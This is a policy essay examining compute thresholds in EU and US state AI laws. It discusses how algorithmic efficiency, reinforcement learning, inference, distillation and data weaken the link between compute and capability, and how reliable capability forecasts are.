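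They accept that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but argue that the threshold does not need to account for this because capability evaluations should test the improved model. Their argument about fine-tuning's small share of compute is more fragile, because it describes how developers divided their compute up to 2024. If the later stages of training came to need as much compute as pre-training, their method would miss half of the total.

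Lawmakers have not followed this advice. Like the AI Act, the three state laws count fine-tuning, and they also name reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". But their definitions do not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different compute totals in Europe and America.

Companies that adapt someone else's model need a separate rule, since they did not do most of the training. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company can take on a developer's duties under the AI Act if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model is in the Act's upper tier, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

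### The thresholds in law

The United States briefly had a federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers had to notify the government, report how they protected the models from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three state laws use the same threshold.

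The EU's AI Act has two tiers. The lower one covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no compute figure for this tier, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines. A model probably belongs to this tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can produce images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP. The consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

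The upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Duties in both tiers have applied since August 2, 2025, and under the guidelines the Commission enforces them with fines from August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that open-source models may be exempt from some duties in the lower tier, but not from the additional duties in the upper tier.

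The American laws define a "frontier model" in almost identical words, as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The definition appears in *California SB 53* (2025), New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the text of the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

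| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change it | Can a developer rebut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, measures to reduce risk, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission, by delegated act | Yes, with evidence that the model does not present systemic risks |
| EU AI Act, lower tier (Commission guideline) | More than 10²³ FLOP and certain types of output | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Yes, the figure is only indicative |
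| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The legislature; a state department recommends updates every year from 2027 | No, the figure is part of the definition |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | The legislature; a state office recommends updates every year from 2028 | No, the figure is part of the definition |
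| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to New York; large developers also need a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The legislature; a state agency recommends updates every year from 2029 | No, the figure is part of the definition |

A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission can adopt without passing a new law. The Commission can therefore change the European threshold more quickly than an American state can change its own, because state agencies can only recommend changes. New York's office may also write rules to implement its law and consider additional reporting requirements, but the statute defines a frontier model.

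A European developer that wants to rebut the presumption must present its evidence when it notifies the Commission, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The most direct argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The evidence can include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. Safety measures are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10²⁵.

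The Act compares a model with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The provider of a new model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore find it easier each year to rebut the presumption, even if the threshold never changes. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier if its training compute is below the threshold.

The lower tier leaves even more room for judgement. Under the guidelines, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, although it exceeds the 10²³ threshold and produces text. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile.

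In the American states, a developer can argue that its model is too specialized to be a foundation model, which the laws define as broadly trained and adaptable to many tasks. But evidence that a foundation model is harmless, or that a smaller one is dangerous, does not change which models the definition covers.

New York's original law was more complex. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says it covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and had compute costs above $100 million. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so the cost test would have excluded some models that exceeded the compute threshold. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the law also covered certain models with similar or equivalent capabilities whose compute cost more than $5 million.

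Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad obligations without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments removed both cost tests from the definition of a frontier model. They also narrowed the group of large developers with extra duties by defining it by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

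Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The main argument for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, falls in a regular way as training compute increases. These relationships are known as scaling laws. As loss falls, models usually get better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and more people are likely to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

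Heim and Koessler argue that no other measure is as practical so early in development, though some are closer to what regulators care about. A capability evaluation needs a model to test. Developers of the largest models may need tens of thousands of chips, so they plan their compute before training begins. This lets a regulator require protection against theft while training is still under way. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and the California and New York definitions include developers that have begun training a model and intend to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

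Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many of its chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas evaluators may need access to much more sensitive details. But the check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centres, because no outside supplier keeps a record of how it uses them.

Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while keeping most of its capability, much as the German banks lowered their default estimates without changing their loans. But training with less compute and the same methods usually produces a weaker model. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. They pay less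 attention to the counting rules, which also give developers some room to reduce the compute they report.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only the chips used in the final training run. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so 10²⁶ operations would cost about $19 million after four years.

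California's law contains several of the same ideas. When the state's Department of Technology recommends a new definition of a frontier model, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because the two are linked only through a chain of imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on things that can't be measured from the model itself, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler also warn that compute may become a worse proxy.

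They propose the compute threshold only as an initial filter to identify models that regulators and developers should examine more closely. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine most of the safeguards. A few precautions can apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. In general, they would let a crude measure trigger light and provisional duties, but require a better measure for burdensome or permanent ones.

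Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Neither threshold is meant to measure how much harm a site or platform does.

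Existing AI laws mostly fit this description. The state laws require large developers to define their own capability thresholds, test their models against them, and publish how they respond to the results. They do not prescribe safeguards for every model above 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act goes further by giving the developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP duties from the start to reduce risks and protect the model, but what the developer must do still depends on the risks it finds.

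This makes a false alarm less burdensome than under a leverage ratio. A safe bank that falls below the minimum has to raise equity or shrink, while the developer of a harmless model above a compute threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, and in Europe can ask to have the classification removed. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the evaluations that might have revealed the danger may never take place.

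### How many models exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The uncertain cases made up almost 40% of the 327 models. The count includes models above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so it gives only a very loose upper limit on how many exceed those thresholds.

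Such counts rely heavily on estimates, because the leading developers have mostly stopped publishing their models' training compute. An outsider can reconstruct it if the developer reveals the number of parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and the training time. Otherwise the range of estimates can be wide. Suppose an analyst knows that a model has 100 billion parameters, but only that it was trained on 10 to 25 trillion tokens. Its training compute could be from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the analyst can't tell whether the EU's upper tier applies.

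A fixed FLOP count also becomes outdated quickly. At fourfold growth per year, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100 chips about 23 days at 50% utilization, so only companies that can obtain computing power on that scale can cross the higher threshold.

The new laws will only partly fill the gap. When a model enters the upper tier, its developer must give the Commission an estimate of its compute to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. The American transparency reports must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its compute. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not how many models they have trained above 10²⁶ operations.

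## What compute tiers leave out

A developer can make a model more capable by using more training compute, better training methods or better data, or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each answer. Compute tiers are based only on training compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the language model developer Cohere, distinguishes two possible errors. Training compute may be a poor guide to a model's capabilities, which may in turn be a poor guide to the harm it causes.

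### Algorithmic efficiency

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations to train today will take

C₀ ÷ gᵗ

operations after t years. The models just below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year, even if nobody tries to avoid it. How quickly this happens depends on g, and estimates of g vary widely.

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which starts from a scaling law:

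L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scale can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers assumed that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it has, by an amount that grows exponentially with time. They fitted those growth rates to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 from the falling prices of open models.

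*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. For each of several capability levels, its author found the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through these record-holders from 2023 to 2025. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average using the author's subjective weights gives a factor of about 60. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

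The lower estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, while the higher one includes later stages of training and measures how little compute a follower needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. The higher estimate is closer to a regulator's concern, but its method probably overstates the efficiency gains. Developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and newer models often use more inference compute, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the required compute falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

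The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The rate of 6 is a middle value.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 10 months |
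| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, then after three years, matching a model at the EU's upper threshold would take less than half the compute of the lower threshold. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, a single H100 chip could by then train an equivalent model in about a day, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the highest rate for three years. But even at the lowest rate, the compute needed for a capability would fall from the American threshold to the EU's upper threshold in about two years.

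The calculation also assumes that small training runs benefit from algorithmic progress as much as large ones. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between parameters and data. If that is right, progress measured on ever larger models overstates how much compute a small run saves, and dangerous capabilities would reach small runs later than the table suggests.

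### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. In 2024, developers learned to scale up reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. Compute used for this training can improve a model much more than the same amount used for pre-training, but a compute threshold counts both equally.

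The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model, o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for further pre-training would have barely changed the scores. However, o1 also uses more compute for each answer, so the extra training did not produce the whole gain, and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o.

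DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published more about its models. Its R1-Zero model correctly answered 10% of the questions in a mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and about 4 × 10²⁴ with reinforcement learning included. The entire improvement took place below the EU's upper threshold.

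The clearest divergence between compute and capability came with GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. For a model trained with 2.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% of it in post-training, that saving could reduce the total to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from twice the EU threshold to less than a quarter of it.

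Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to compare the capabilities of these models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 in a high reasoning setting has 2.65. Pre-training GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, notes. Ten times the compute and nearly two years of other improvements therefore came with a gain of 0.49, while GPT-5 gained another 0.56 with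 less training compute. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 a year. A single scale hides differences between tasks, but it would take a large error to reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, tmychow finds that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected for its compute. This suggests that pre-training still works, but OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary, because OpenAI had lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a larger model. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

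Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projects about $9 billion for 2025. Much of this spending went to experiments, which a compute threshold leaves out. GPT-5 may therefore have taken more total computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

Reinforcement learning is also becoming a larger share of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train models to reason has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. This faster growth cannot continue for much longer, because reinforcement learning would soon use up the whole compute budget. In the meantime, Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would miss a growing share of the training that makes models more capable.

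### Inference compute

The thresholds leave out inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice attach no duty to it. The three American state laws also define a frontier model by its training. The EU does count the inference used to generate synthetic training data, but not the inference a model runs once people start using it.

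More inference lets a model reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute on a task, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 27 times the normal inference compute. The 0.7 is a summary of research in which ten times the inference compute was often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute. Across that range, the model using 10,000 times its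 normal inference compute could match one trained with anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. Many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference does not help, and raising the plateau takes research. Extra inference helps most on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and much less on tasks that depend on intuition. But developers were raising the plateaus quickly. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

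Cost also limits the use of extra inference, because someone has to pay for it on every task, while the developer pays for training only once. A criminal who steals or downloads a small model may not be able to afford the extra inference, but a government or the developer could. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous uses require a lot of inference, they may only be possible in large data centres, which governments could monitor. Leaving out inference compute is therefore a bigger problem for predicting what a well-funded user can achieve than what an amateur can.

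Ord points out that current thresholds classify models, whereas inference compute depends on how people use them. If inference counted toward the legal total, the same model could fall below the threshold when drafting a letter and above it when spending a week on a hard problem. Its developer could not know before release which duties would apply.

### Distillation and other hidden inputs

A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its larger "teacher". It learns to copy the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which contain more information than the right answer alone. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was a small model with narrow abilities, so those percentages may not hold for a modern one. Distillation has nevertheless become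 standard among leading developers. Meta trained its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth.

The total compute used to make a distilled model includes training the teacher, running it to produce examples, and training the student, but the EU does not count the teacher's training. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while producing the examples and training the student together took 5 × 10²⁴. Only the teacher is above the threshold, although the student may be nearly as capable and need much less compute to run.

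Counting the teacher's compute in full would create the opposite error. A weak student that learned a single task from a powerful teacher would count as a frontier model, and so would every other student of that teacher. Leaving out the teacher's compute is less dangerous than it first appears, because a student generally learns abilities that its teacher already has. Regulators who have examined the teacher know what to look for in the student. They lose that advantage if the teacher was never released or belongs to a developer they cannot regulate.

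Synthetic data and reward models raise the same problem. Generating text with GPT-4o accounted for about 25% of the pre-training compute budget of phi-4, a small model, although Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The EU also doesn't count the compute used to train reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI's researchers gave reward models part of the credit for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

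Ansari cites research describing several ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold. Most of them are also ordinary ways to save money, so a regulator will rarely be able to tell whether a developer was avoiding the rule. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, contrasts compute thresholds with American rules that treat banks differently by size. Banks generally want to grow, even though large banks face stricter rules. Developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

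### Data, safeguards, tools and deployment

Better data can make a model more capable without more compute. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, cites research showing that removing duplicate and low-quality text lets a developer train on less. Epoch AI suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be better data. The subject of the data matters too. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. By mid-2024, one such model had used six times that many without appearing much more dangerous than its predecessors. Two other models with biological abilities probably fell outside the category because they were trained mostly on other data.

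Safeguards can make a model less dangerous without changing its compute much. In Hooker's example, two models trained with the same number of operations fall in the same tier, even though only one has had safety training. The EU deliberately does not accept safeguards as evidence against its presumption of systemic risk. This policy is easiest to justify for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can often remove built-in safeguards with further training. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add outside controls, such as filters on what users ask, but these do not change the model's compute tier.

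Tools extend what a model can do after training. Epoch AI reports that o3 did significantly better on a benchmark with access to tools, and that Claude Code, a product that connects Anthropic's models to programming tools, makes them far more capable as coding assistants. Hooker mentions search systems that supply up-to-date information and models that can take in whole books with a question. A company can also connect several small models into one system, and it is unclear whether a threshold should apply to each model or to their total compute.

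Finally, compute tiers leave out the scale of deployment. A model used by a hundred million people can cause more harm than the same model used by a thousand, but its training compute is the same. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how much inference each task needs. Ord cites an estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. More inference can make each copy more capable while reducing the number of copies, and training compute reflects neither change.

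### The objections of Hooker and Newsom

Hooker published her essay in July 2024, when she led Cohere's research laboratory. It brought together many of these objections before most of the evidence existed. She concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She predicted that smaller models would keep improving and that gains made outside traditional training would weaken the link between compute and performance, so a fixed threshold would miss models that deserved an audit.

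Some of her original evidence only partly supported her conclusion. She showed that the best score on a public leaderboard by a model with no more than 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years, and that many larger models scored lower than the best small ones. But a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough data, so comparing models by parameters doesn't show how much compute they used. Large models that are old and badly trained are also easy to outscore.

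Later evidence supports her first two predictions much more directly. The estimates of algorithmic efficiency compare training compute, and GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 while probably using less of it. The evidence only partly confirms her third prediction. R1-Zero shows that a model can gain strong reasoning abilities below 10²⁵ FLOP, but not that it was dangerous enough to need the upper tier's duties.

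Hooker also thought the next significant gain in efficiency would probably need an entirely different architecture, but the large gains Epoch AI describes came from new ways of training. Her complaint that the laws did not say how to count FLOP was fair in 2024, although the European Commission's guidelines resolved much of it a year later.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. He said, as quoted in Transformer, that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Later events support his doubt that computation alone identifies the riskiest systems, though they cannot settle what the law should measure. But regulators who set compute aside need some other way to choose which of the thousands of new models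 to evaluate. A year later, with Newsom still governor, California enacted SB 53, which again defines a frontier model by its training compute.

### Compute as a filter for frontier models

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all these objections, because they want compute only as a first filter. For that purpose, it would not matter that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 if both were above the threshold. Transformer argues that abandoning the filter would mean either testing every new model, which many start-ups could not afford, or selecting models by something like the number of users, which nobody knows until after release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate the risks of AI systems well. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing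 among the models with the largest compute budgets.

This defence depends on where the threshold is set. In 2024 Transformer reported that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. In 2025 Epoch AI found that this was no longer true and that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than about three times the compute of GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. That implies about 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so these models would have used less than about 3 × 10²⁵. Even if GPT-4 used twice the implied amount, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them. The European threshold is low enough to catch models of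 this size, but it also includes more models that are no longer at the frontier.

The filter also has to keep working after a capability first appears. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models in general lag by about four months.

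Suppose a frontier model takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times the EU threshold. The table shows how much compute a follower would need to match it later at each rate of improvement.

| Yearly improvement | After four months | After one year | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 12 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| 16 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
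| 60 times | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 3 months |

With a four-month lag, the first open-weight model to catch up would still be above the threshold at every rate except the highest. By the end of a year, a developer could match the original model with compute at or below the threshold at all four rates. It would therefore take between three months and a year for equally capable models to fall below a fixed threshold. This would take longer if the original model were further above the threshold, and less time if followers also used distillation or more inference, which efficiency estimates based on training compute may not fully capture.

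A few months may be enough if regulators want the tier to warn them that a dangerous ability has become possible. They can test the first models to have it, and what they learn will help them test later ones. But a few months is very little time if they want to keep that ability under control, especially once people can download a model that has it and remove the safeguards. Transformer's defence covers only the warning and explicitly leaves aside what to do when dangerous capabilities spread to smaller models.

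Moving the threshold cannot serve both purposes. Hyperdimensional points out that if regulators keep raising it to follow the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach the same capabilities below it. If they leave it where it is, cheaper computing will bring more of the industry above it, including many models that are no longer remarkable. Barnett thinks regulators may need to lower it as dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, but that would bring in ordinary models even faster. If the compute required fell sixfold each year, regulators would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁵ to less than 5 × 10²² within three years, and at least 201 models were already above 10²³ by mid-2025.

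## How reliable capability forecasts and evaluations are

Regulators who doubt that compute is a good guide to danger can try to assess a model's abilities directly. They can only forecast those abilities before training, but they can measure them afterwards with capability evaluations. Forecasts go wrong mainly because nobody knows which abilities a better model will have. Evaluations can mislead when a test is too short, unlike real work or open to cheating.

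### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. Developers often state the loss as log-perplexity:

Log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower values are better.

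OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log loss of several models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that the new abilities would appear at those values. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

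Steady improvement on individual steps can produce a sudden jump in a model's ability to complete a whole task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. Even a forecaster who perfectly predicted the accuracy of each step would need to know how many steps the task has and whether mistakes can be corrected to predict how often the model completes it.

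Performance on many real tasks is less regular than this. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as pre-training loss falls. The results fitted a linear scaling law closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance first falls and then recovers. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a task of the second kind, judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at it, so a forecaster extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

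Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers score the tasks. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, better metrics reduce it but do not eliminate it. The review also describes a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pre-trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. This helps a developer who is enlarging a model without changing its data, but is much less useful to a regulator comparing companies that train on different data.

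Later training further weakens the link between loss and capability. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses in OpenAI's figures, despite nearly three years of large capability gains between them. Most of those gains came from reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, and Pachocki accepts that such reasoning does not lower perplexity. A regulator who knows a model's planned compute and data can therefore forecast its loss quite well, but its capabilities much less well.

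### The forecasting record

Experts' direct forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

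Experts also seem to have underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast that the best model would score 14% in 2026, but GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has scored 33% on one problem set. A score on one set isn't quite what the experts were forecasting, but the gap is large. The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasts varied. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

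Specialists who extrapolate from data have also underestimated the pace of progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, measured by the time it takes a person. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters thought this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated its length at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. They could not be more precise because Astra solved nearly all of their test.

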